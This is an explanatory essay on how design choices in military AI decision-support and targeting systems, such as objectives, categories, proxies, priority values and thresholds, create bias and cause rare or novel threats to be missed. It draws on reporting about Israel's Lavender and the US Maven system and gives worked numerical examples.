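# Bias in what military AI is set to look for, and how it handles rare and unusual threats

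## What are these systems set to look for, and what counts as bias?

A military AI decision support system is software that analyses data and gives staff assessments or recommendations, leaving the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to search video, satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted communications for signs of a threat, and increasingly to propose targets. Before a system runs, people decide what it should look for, which examples it learns from and how much each kind of error counts. Those choices can make it good at recognising familiar threats and poor at recognising rare ones. They can also make it flag something harmless because it looks unlike the harmless examples it learned from.

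These systems appeal to militaries largely because there is more footage and imagery than analysts can view, so something has to choose what they look at first. By 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of footage, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

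Computers have helped with this for decades, mostly by following fixed rules. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn patterns from large sets of examples, so their behaviour depends heavily on what those examples contain. Nadibaidze and colleagues group them by whether they describe what is there, predict what may happen, or recommend what to do. Many systems do more than one.

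### One vehicle, from sensor to decision

Suppose the staff of a military base beside a public road want warning of any vehicle carrying a bomb. Early one morning, a white van approaches.

The first step is collection, in which cameras on the fence and a drone overhead record the road. No camera covers a track through the fields behind the base, so nothing that travels along it enters the system. In the detection step, a computer-vision model, which is software that has learned to find things in images, marks a patch of pixels as a vehicle. Classification then labels the vehicle by type, such as van, bus or lorry, and perhaps by pattern of movement, such as three passes in an hour. Next, the system scores the van on how closely it resembles vehicles that proved dangerous in the past, and ranks it against the rest of the morning's traffic. An analyst reviews the top of that list, compares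 each entry with other information, and accepts or rejects it. Finally, guards stop the van at a barrier, a commander orders an attack, or the van drives on.

An object missed at one stage stays missed at all the later ones. If the detector misclassifies the van as a shadow, or the ranking puts it four-hundredth, the analyst never gets to judge it.

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, follows roughly this path. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in live video, and people check the labels. A user who picks a target can compare nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch its effects in the same interface. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more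 than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system.

US joint doctrine, in *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the work a little differently, into the steps find, fix, track, target and engage, where "fix" means to establish something's position. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* ends the list with assess and calls the sequence by its nickname, the kill chain. Detection and classification come early in that chain, usually well before anyone chooses a weapon.

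Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human review, using sensor data and target characteristics that people defined beforehand. Its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) places such weapons in only one phase of the targeting cycle, the execution of the mission. Decision support can also enter earlier, when staff draw up target lists, and later, when they assess the damage. An autonomous gun that mistakes the white van for a bomber fires on it, whereas the same mistake in decision support software hurts someone only if a person believes it and acts on it.

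The same equipment can fall on either side of the definition depending on a setting. For example, the US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

People disagree about how much the human decision matters. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that a person formally authorises the use of force but argue that the software has already framed the choice. In their example, an analyst picks from a ranked list that the system has produced, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. Both descriptions can be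 accurate, because an officer may make a real decision about every entry on the list but have no say over what the list leaves out.

### What people settle in advance

Target-setting covers the choices people make before use about what a system should look for: its objective, categories, priorities and starting list of targets. Blanchard and Bruun point out that people may have to settle target types as early as the design stage, for decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. At the base, someone chose to have the system score vehicles, so a man on foot with a heavy rucksack gets no score, however oddly he behaves.

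Cameras cannot see a bomb inside a closed van, so the designers need a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want to detect. They might choose a van that rides low at the rear, or one that passes along the fence repeatedly. Proxies are unavoidable in this work and always somewhat wrong. For example, a builder's van full of cement also rides low.

The designers then assemble training data, the examples from which the system learns. Here these are old recordings of the road, each with a label from a person: dangerous or harmless. During training the software adjusts itself to make some quantity as small or as large as possible, and that quantity is its objective function. A common choice is the average error over all the examples:

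average error = (error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example N) / N

If a wrong answer counts as one and a right answer as zero, the average error is the share of recordings that the system gets wrong. Each recording counts equally unless someone decides otherwise. The staff want to stop bombs, but the software minimises its average error on old recordings, and reducing that error may not stop more bombs.

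After training, the system gives each new vehicle a score. A reported real case is Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that processed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, it gave high scores to people it classified as likely couriers for terrorist groups and low scores to civilians. The system alerts its users only when a score is above a threshold, which someone must choose.

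In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles pass the base in one day and four of them are dangerous. With the threshold at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system flags 12 vehicles, two of them dangerous. It therefore has two misses (real threats it does not flag) and ten false alarms (harmless vehicles it flags). The staff lower the threshold to 0.5, and the system now flags 90 vehicles, three of them dangerous, which leaves one miss and 87 false alarms. Lowering the threshold can reduce misses but tends to add false alarms. The fourth dangerous vehicle is a bakery van that the system wrongly scored at 0.1, about the same as ordinary traffic. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag most of the traffic, so no usable threshold can make up for the wrong score.

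### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" has at least two meanings in this debate, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has tried to distinguish. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe a neutral sense, in which bias is any lean toward some characteristic, environment or behaviour. For example, a self-driving car trained on London's streets will perform better in London. Designers may want such a lean. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025) gives the example of a weapon programmed to target one type of enemy tank.

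In the other sense, bias is by definition a fault: a system treats some groups of people systematically worse than others, for example by recognising light-skinned civilians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The 2025 report uses this meaning because it is the one that worries states in international discussions, so the report covers unintended, systemic unfairness toward individuals or groups.

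The neutral sense of bias is more useful for understanding missed threats. A system built to find tanks will probably miss an enemy that arrives in pickup trucks because of how people set it up, even though it treats nobody unfairly. Bias in this wider sense is a systematic lean toward or against some kinds of threat, object or person, and unfair treatment of people is one form of it. Whether the lean is a fault depends partly on what the system encounters, so the same tank-finding system may work well in one war and badly in the next.

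Both SIPRI papers trace bias to society and to how systems are developed and used. They focus on unfairness, but the same sources can also cause systems to miss threats.

Bias in society enters these systems mainly through their data. Blanchard and Bruun imagine a dataset that correctly records where armed forces have targeted terrorist cells in a region. If those forces watched some places far more closely than others, the record reflects where they looked as well as where the cells were. People in the most closely watched places may then come under more suspicion. The record will also contain few examples from places that nobody watched, so a system trained on it will learn little about threats from those places.

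Development covers the choices builders make about the system, including labels, proxies, training objectives and performance measures. SIPRI discusses prepaid phone cards and movement in armed groups as possible signs that someone is a fighter. But in some communities, civilians commonly use prepaid phones, and men carry weapons to hunt or celebrate. A designer who does not know this builds a system that wrongly flags civilians as fighters.

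Bias can also appear when a system is used in conditions its designers did not anticipate. A threat-detection tool trained on rural data may be inaccurate in a city. A place can also change so that the training data no longer match it, which is called data drift. SIPRI gives the example of the share of people with disabilities, which can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. Users also influence a system that keeps learning from their responses. An analyst who always dismisses buses would gradually cause it to rank buses lower.

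The 2025 report describes plausible ways bias could cause harm, but it has no measured error rates from deployed systems, so it doesn't show how often this happens in the field. Its evidence comes from published literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts worked through hypothetical cases.

The SIPRI report also gives little attention to lawful targets that a system misses. It describes two ways a system can harm civilians. The system may mistake a civilian for a lawful target, which is a false alarm, or it may fail to detect that civilians are present, so that a commander underestimates the harm an attack would do. The second failure can occur, for instance, when a system uses phone activity as a proxy for people in a place where few people have phones. The report acknowledges that a system might also fail to detect lawful targets. For example, one that has learned only from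 images of male combatants may overlook women who fight. But SIPRI sets such failures aside because they "do not pose humanitarian risks". The 2024 paper similarly defines a false negative as a threat that a system takes for a non-threat, but then discusses harm to civilians from flawed targeting, surveillance and aid.

This exclusion is reasonable for an attacking force, since a strike that never happens for lack of a target injures nobody. It seems much harder to justify for a system that guards something, because people die if the software at the base misses the van. An attack that defenders fail to recognise in time, such as Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, can kill hundreds of civilians. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) finds that policy debates often mention bias but rarely discuss it in depth, and missed threats get even less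 attention.

Humanitarian discussions of military AI already recognize the problem of scarce examples. SIPRI notes that datasets often contain too few examples of surrender, and that a system that recognizes only raised arms as surrender may overlook other ways of giving up. A shortage of examples creates much the same problem for detecting unusual attacks.

### Non-standard threats

A non-standard threat is one whose form or method is rare or absent in past records. The term covers three situations that need different remedies.

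Some threats are rare but known. The base's recordings might include two motorcycle attacks among thousands of harmless journeys. The system has a category for such an attack but very few examples to learn from.

Other threats are known but disguised. The bakery van that scored 0.1 is an example. The records include many vehicle bombs, but this attacker borrowed a van that delivers bread every morning and kept to its usual route, so on camera it looks like a normal delivery. More recordings of past attacks would probably help little, but a different sensor or a phone call to the bakery might help.

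Other threats do not appear in the records that the system learned from. For example, a lorry might park legally two kilometres away, open its roof and release a swarm of small armed drones. The software may label it "parked lorry", which is correct but does not identify the threat. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise a related worry that a system rewarded for decisions consistent with existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics, because such tactics are by definition hard to anticipate in training data.

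A threat can move from one group to another. After the first drone attack from a lorry, someone can label the recording and retrain the system, so the method becomes rare but known. An attacker who learns of the retraining may disguise the lorry.

Harmless things can be non-standard too. A foreign charity's ambulance with unfamiliar markings might pass the base four times because the driver is lost. If the staff set the system to flag everything unlike its past records, it may catch the lorry, but it will also flag the ambulance.

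## How does the choice of objective favour some threats over others?

The lorry full of drones gets past the base's system partly because the designers chose to have it predict whether a vehicle resembles earlier vehicle bombs. They could have had it predict whether a vehicle will injure someone in the next hour, or whether its driver belongs to an armed group. A system that predicts membership would give a high score to a retired fighter on a harmless trip and a low one to an attacker who acts alone.

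The question about injuries is closest to what the staff care about, but the software needs examples to learn from, and the base has recorded very few injuries. Recordings of known bombs and lists of known group members are easier to get, so designers are tempted to train the software to predict whatever they already have labels for.

The enemy a system is first built to find matters too. Bode and Bhila, researchers writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, point out that the US military first developed Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, to help label data for its campaign against the Islamic State. Its developers therefore had particular groups of people in mind. This doesn't prove that Maven is worse at finding other enemies, but anyone using such a system in a new war would want to test whether it is.

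### Categories and labels

Designers also decide which categories exist. If the base's system has only cars, vans, buses and lorries, it labels a lorry with an opening roof the same as any other lorry. Bode and Bhila warn that categories can be too coarse for a model to pick up what matters, and that in the confusion of war a system may lack the right category.

Finer categories create a different problem because each contains fewer examples. Suppose the base has recordings of 300 lorries. If the designers split them into 15 types, each type has 20 examples on average, and the type with an opening roof may have only two.

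Categories for people are even harder to define, because there is often disagreement about who counts as a member of an armed group. In February 2026 Israel killed Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old from a village in southern Lebanon. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his family described him as a former Hezbollah fighter who had moved to an administrative role. He spent the ceasefire coordinating repair workers and civil defence crews. Israel said he worked on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure.

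A system with a single category for Hezbollah members would treat Turmus the same on either account. If it had separate categories for fighters and administrators, his score would depend on whose description the labeller believed. The newspaper lists several kinds of data that could have drawn attention to him, from drone footage to phone records, but doesn't establish which did.

### Proxies

Designers need proxies most when the enemy wears no uniform, because they must then describe a fighter by what he does and owns. SIPRI lists the prepaid phone card as one such proxy. Bruun and Bo add that migrant workers often use these cards, so the proxy's errors will fall disproportionately on them.

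Two hypothetical districts each have 5,000 adults, 50 of them fighters. In both, 40 of the fighters use prepaid SIM cards. So do 200 civilians in the first district and 2,000 in the second, where many migrant workers live. A system that treats a prepaid SIM card as a sign of a fighter flags 240 people in the first district and 2,040 in the second. The second district appears to have more than eight times as many suspects, although the threat is the same. The system also misses the ten fighters in each district who have ordinary phone contracts.

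A group of armed men is a similar proxy. A system that relies on it can flag hunters and miss a fighting unit that travels in separate cars with its rifles in the boot. Objects raise the same difficulty when their status depends on how people use them. Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that looks for temporary command centres and mistakes a peaceful religious gathering for one.

Designers use proxies for civilians as well as for fighters. One is phone activity, which can miss people who own phones but have no way to charge them. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an Israeli tool for monitoring the evacuation of parts of Gaza and questioned whether location data from phone masts was accurate enough to inform military decisions.

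### What each category is worth

Analysts and weapons are limited, so someone has to decide which targets come first. The US general Michael Kurilla, quoted in the defence trade magazine ADT (2022), said AI software can find hundreds of targets across a large area and rank them against a high-priority target list, which determines what the force strikes with the resources it has. He said this takes seconds, where people would need hours or even days.

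A simple way to produce such a ranking is to multiply two numbers:

priority score = probability × assigned value

Suppose the system gives a shape under a net a 0.3 probability of being a missile launcher, and the staff have given launchers a value of 10, so the shape scores 3.0. A nearby truck has a 0.9 probability of being a converted civilian vehicle, but converted vehicles have a value of 1, so it scores 0.9. The analyst sees the suspected launcher first. If the attack comes from the truck, the system has ranked the real threat below a shape that is probably not a launcher.

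A better camera or more training examples of converted trucks would hardly help. Even if the system became certain about the truck, the truck's score would rise only to 1.0, and anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a launcher would still outrank it. Only a change in the value assigned to the truck or the launcher can reverse the order. The truck moves ahead once its value exceeds 3.0 / 0.9, or about 3.3. At a value of 4, for example, it scores 3.6.

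The staff could calculate the value by multiplying the chance that a converted truck is being used for an attack by the damage such an attack would do. If one converted truck in 100 is being used for an attack, and an attack does 100 units of damage, the value is 1. If new intelligence suggests that the share is one in 20, the value rises to 5 and the truck scores 4.5. The 0.9, which is easy to misread as a 90 per cent chance of an attack, stays the same because it measures only the system's confidence that the truck is a conversion.

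Raising the value assigned to trucks can leave launchers unreviewed. Suppose the area contains 25 suspected launchers and 60 converted trucks, all with the probabilities above, and the analyst has time for 20 entries. At a truck value of 1 the analyst reviews only launchers, and at 5 only trucks. The change is therefore justified only if the trucks warrant the higher value.

It isn't obvious who would revise the low value assigned to trucks. An analyst may notice something odd about the trucks but see only the final ranking, not the values behind it. The engineers can change the value but know little about local trucks. The commander's staff normally own the high-priority target list, and they will want evidence before they revise it. The best evidence would come from inspecting trucks, but hardly anyone inspects them because their value is low. The evidence will therefore probably come from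 another source, such as an informer, a captured plan or an attack that has already happened.

Bode and Bhila describe how this kind of loop can work against people. If a system keeps flagging people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood, and nobody corrects it, the earlier flags can become a reason to suspect everyone who fits the description. Too much attention keeps suspicion high, the reverse of the truck example, where a lack of attention keeps the value low.

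### Counting targets

Developers, and the units that use their software, also have to show results. If the base's contract with its developers rewards the number of alerts, the lower threshold looks more than seven times as good because it flags 90 vehicles instead of 12, although it catches only one more dangerous vehicle. If the contract rewards the share of alerts that turn out to be right, the developers do best by flagging only the most obvious bomb of the day, which gives them a perfect record but misses three other dangerous vehicles.

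The number of targets produced is an especially tempting measure because it is easy to count. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that Israel had gone from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 in a single day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these are rates of production, which don't imply an equal rise in airstrikes. The rates also don't measure how many targets were correctly identified or how much each one mattered.

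Speed has military value, since a force that finds valid targets too slowly loses the chance to hit them. But the number of targets can rise because intelligence has improved or because someone has widened the definition of a target, and widening the definition is much quicker than improving intelligence. The number is informative only while every target has to pass the same test. This problem is older than AI, since US commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Dorsey (2025) traces the reliance on numbers in targeting from that war to today's AI systems.

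### Lavender

The best-known dispute over these choices concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine published with Local Call, relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023 and had worked with AI targeting tools.

According to these sources, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. It learned from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for similar characteristics in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a target machine of this kind without naming Lavender. Signs that could raise a person's rating include sharing a WhatsApp group with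 a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

All of these are proxies, and the war made some of them much less reliable. Almost the entire population of Gaza had to leave home, so frequent moves no longer distinguished militants from civilians. People lost their phones or gave them to relatives. One officer said the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or some other man, and the army bombed that man instead.

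People inside the military disputed the labels. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If the software learns to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of membership, it will also give higher ratings to other people who make similar calls, including many who were not in the training data. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, as well as militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

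It also matters which militants the army already had on record. Israeli intelligence had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders, and one officer said that the army did not know who the junior operatives were. Woodcock and Rehak, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research paper on Lavender, say that the system used positive-unlabelled learning. This method starts from a few confirmed cases, here known militants, and a large number of people whom nobody has labelled either way. In its simplest form, it estimates how likely it is that someone with a given set of data is already on the confirmed list:

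P(on the list) = P(militant) × P(on the list, if militant)

If intelligence had been equally likely to identify every kind of militant, the ranking would be sound. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of people with profile A and 10 per cent of people with profile B are militants, but intelligence has identified half of the militants in A and only one in 20 of those in B. People with profile A would then score 0.05 and people with profile B 0.005, a tenth as much, even though both are equally likely to be militants. Developers can correct for this if they know how the list was compiled. Woodcock and Rehak base their account on investigative journalism, so it remains unconfirmed whether Lavender worked this way or whether anyone made such a correction.

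The investigation reported that, at its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, a total that depended on the threshold used. A senior officer said that superiors constantly pressed for more targets, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough of them. At times the army also defined an operative more broadly, and the system then proposed police officers and civil defence staff, who in his view did not really endanger soldiers. The added targets had less military value, and another source called the low-ranking men on the list "garbage targets".

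The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then approved its general use. The sample is a weak basis for applying the 10 per cent error rate to all 37,000 people, which would give 3,700 mistakes, because a check made at one threshold doesn't give the error rate at a lower one, where the matches are weaker. The check also covered only people whom Lavender had selected, so it could not show how many militants the system had missed.

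The definition of an error is also uncertain. +972 Magazine first describes the 90 per cent as accuracy in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and later the other 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. A civil defence worker on the Hamas government's payroll might be a correct result under the first definition but an error under the second. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who labelled the training data, they would have counted errors caused by that labelling as correct results.

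One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man the system had wrongly marked.

Two of the sources also said that in the first weeks the army allowed attacks expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. For senior commanders, the sources said, it several times approved attacks expected to kill more than 100. These limits are a form of assigned value, because they set how many civilian deaths the army would accept to kill a target of each rank. The officers said the army applied the limit for junior militants without weighing each case.

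### The military's reply, and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a longer statement, published by the Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

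Parts of the two accounts could both be true, because the military is describing its directives, and soldiers under pressure don't always follow directives in the way that would rule out what the officers say happened. But the accounts conflict directly on whether the software makes predictions about people, and the evidence on that point favours the officers. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his team ranks the results and sets a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The magazine presents the tool as a machine like Lavender, so it may be a different or earlier one.

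Later reporting is consistent with this. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender dates from 2020 and scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. They named shared WhatsApp groups, frequent changes of address and phone number, and appearing in Hamas files as factors. In 2026 former intelligence staff spoke to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, whose report Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises. One recalled untrained reservists searching for the least important targets they could find and marking anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. If that is accurate, people could apply a loose label without an algorithm.

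In a public explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) objected that media reports about Lavender relied on unidentified sources. It also told the Washington Post, in remarks carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Outsiders cannot check either side's figures, and no independent body has audited the 10 per cent error rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but says that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems. The evidence that Lavender scored people is therefore fairly strong, while claims about the error rate and the 20-second reviews still depend mostly on the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine.

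### When is a lean justified?

A developer could fairly object that every system has to favour something, since software that gave equal weight to every object and sign would be useless for choosing what to look at. Bode and Bhila accept this, but complain that defining bias in this technical way can distract from the harm that some biases do to particular groups of people.

SIPRI's example of an enemy tank shows a bias that can be justified. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, civilians hardly ever drive one, and its shape is good evidence of what it is. The category closely matches what the system is meant to find, so a system that favours tanks will make few harmful mistakes. Bruun and Bo similarly see the least risk in autonomous weapons attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in places without civilians. A rule that favours young men with several phones is much harder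 to justify, because the link between those traits and being a threat is weak and varies from one town to the next.

Favouring one threat is also easier to justify when something else covers the threats that get lower priority as a result. The launcher's value of 10 may be sensible if a missile could kill hundreds of people and guards already search every truck at a checkpoint. If the army closes the checkpoint, the same value leaves the trucks unwatched, and someone needs to tell the people who set it.

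## What happens when a threat is missing from the training data?

Giving converted trucks a higher value helps only if the system can recognise them. It learns to do so from examples, and armed forces have few examples of many of the things they most want to find.

An army can't film more enemy missile launchers whenever it needs them, the way a self-driving car company can film more pedestrians, because the enemy hides its launchers. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article from the news site Defense One, says that a military may have a lot of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind, because nobody on the battlefield had a use for the rest. Cameras on a base's fence see vehicles from the side, so a huge archive of overhead footage would be less useful for training their AI than its size suggests.

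A large training set can still contain few images of a rare threat. Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* puts the programme's training data at 4 million or more labelled images of military objects. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, says that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. At that rate, 4 million images would be enough for 400 algorithms if they were spread evenly. They almost certainly aren't, since ordinary lorries are far easier to photograph than a launcher the enemy has rarely shown in public.

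Radar images are harder to get. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, but labelling the pictures usually takes an expert. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey from China's National University of Defense Technology, lists the public datasets. MSTAR, a standard one from the mid-1990s, has 14,557 images of ten types of vehicle. A set of aircraft images from 2022 has only 144. The largest vehicle set, from 2026, has 194,324 images but covers only 40 types. Armed forces presumably hold more images in secret, but outside researchers can't learn from those or find mistakes in their labels.

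Developers can fill some gaps with artificial images, known as synthetic data. They might build a computer model of a launcher and render it from a hundred angles, in rain, at dusk and half covered by a net. The system then also learns any errors in the computer model. Zhou and colleagues warn that differences between simulated and measured radar images often limit how far simulated images can replace real ones. Developers also have to think of an object before they can model it. Synthetic images may help with a launcher that the enemy has shown twice, but probably nobody would have thought to model a lorry with an opening roof before the first attack from one.

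### When the world changes

Real training examples mostly come from past wars. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's models first learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Of more than 1,500 algorithms, the programme kept about two dozen for use there. Some of the others may have been duplicates or meant for different tasks, so they did not necessarily all fail.

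Snow and wrecked tanks are common in war. This mismatch between old examples and a changed world is called data drift. Snow at the base changes how the same van looks. If the local bus company replaces its buses with minibuses, the mix of traffic changes. A sign can also lose its meaning. A van that rides low at the rear might deserve suspicion, but not if a quarry has opened down the road and half the vans now ride low. In Gaza, frequent house moves lost their meaning as a sign of militancy because of mass displacement.

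The software keeps producing scores during these changes. Staff will notice the drop in accuracy only if someone regularly checks a sample of its answers against what the vehicles turned out to be. Snow is fairly easy to detect by comparing this month's images with the training images. The quarry is harder to detect because a low van looks the same as it did before. Target records also go out of date, as in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

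The usual remedy is to retrain the system on recent recordings, but these can be collected only after conditions change, and they must then be labeled. An army that enters a new country may have to fight for months with a system trained on data from somewhere else.

### The Air Force test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an example that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, gave in 2021 of what can happen when training examples are too narrow. Developers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. They then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but was confident that it was right 90 per cent of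 the time.

A missile on its launcher is recognisable from an oblique angle, which shows its side, the wheels below and perhaps a long shadow. From overhead it may look like little more than a thin bar, and several together can look like pipes or parked trailers. A program that had learned to rely on the wheels would lack the feature it needed to identify the missile. Simpson blamed the training data for the result and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former navy pilot, calls this kind of system brittle, because it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

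The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show how much each one mattered. Simpson gave round figures, and the article doesn't give the number of images or separate misses from false alarms. The 25 per cent figure came from a test of an experimental program, but Air Force Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions", which makes it sound like a result from operations. The test is now too old to indicate how well current systems perform.

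If a program reports 90 per cent confidence for each of 1,000 detections, its users should expect about 100 errors. If its accuracy were only 25 per cent, 750 of the detections would be wrong. Staff who saved time by checking only detections with confidence below 80 per cent would check none of the 1,000.

### Where Maven's 60 per cent comes from

Articles about Maven often say that it identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Two separate results, more than six years apart, give that number.

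In a trial in the Middle East in December 2017, Maven's algorithms analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone. Defense One (2017) reported that after a few days the algorithms correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, such as people, cars and types of building. Just over a week into the trial, after a handful of software updates, they correctly identified around 80 per cent.

The accuracy figures that people quote for Maven today come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, which repeated the data in March 2026, Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate overall, while human analysts were 84 per cent accurate. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg report, identifies the analysts as members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had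 been testing Maven for targeting since 2020. The Air Force Times article uses the present tense, but the figures describe Maven in 2024 or earlier.

An overall figure like this depends heavily on the mix of test images. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent in bad weather. Its overall accuracy is 60 per cent if a quarter of the images show bad weather, but 40 per cent if three quarters do. The published data also include no separate figure for human analysts in bad weather, though they would presumably do worse too.

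A single percentage also doesn't show which kind of error the system makes. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That figure measures false alarms, not how many people and vehicles the software missed. Special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. But during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

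Newer accuracy figures are hard to find. CSIS says that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but the gains it reports from those exercises are in staffing. About 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the platform, declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran. Kraus notes that the programme's budget is classified and that it has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests. Maven probably recognises objects better than it did in 2024, because computer vision has advanced quickly since then, but there is no public figure for how much better.

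Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, though so much of the programme is secret that this doesn't establish that it didn't. The article also describes the 2019 US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and cost a third his right arm. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. An accuracy test would count this detection as a success because the object was a vehicle, but correctly recognising a vehicle is not enough to establish that it is a threat.

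### An object that belongs to no category

So far, the system has had a category for the object, even if it had few examples or the wrong ones. Suppose a small tracked robot carrying explosives comes up the road towards the base. The system has three categories (motorcycle, car and lorry), and its training data included no robots.

An ordinary classifier first gives the object a raw score for each category, according to how well it matches. Here the scores are 4 for motorcycle, 1 for car and 0 for lorry. A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages:

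share of a category = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all categories)

The number e is about 2.718. The three results are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives about 94 per cent for motorcycle, 5 per cent for car and 2 per cent for lorry. (These add up to 101 because of rounding.) The formula always divides the full 100 per cent among the known categories, so it leaves nothing for "none of these".

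Subtracting 10 from every raw score gives −6, −9 and −10. The object now matches all three categories far less well, but the percentages stay the same because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The 94 per cent therefore means that motorcycle is by far the best answer on the list, not that the object is probably a motorcycle.

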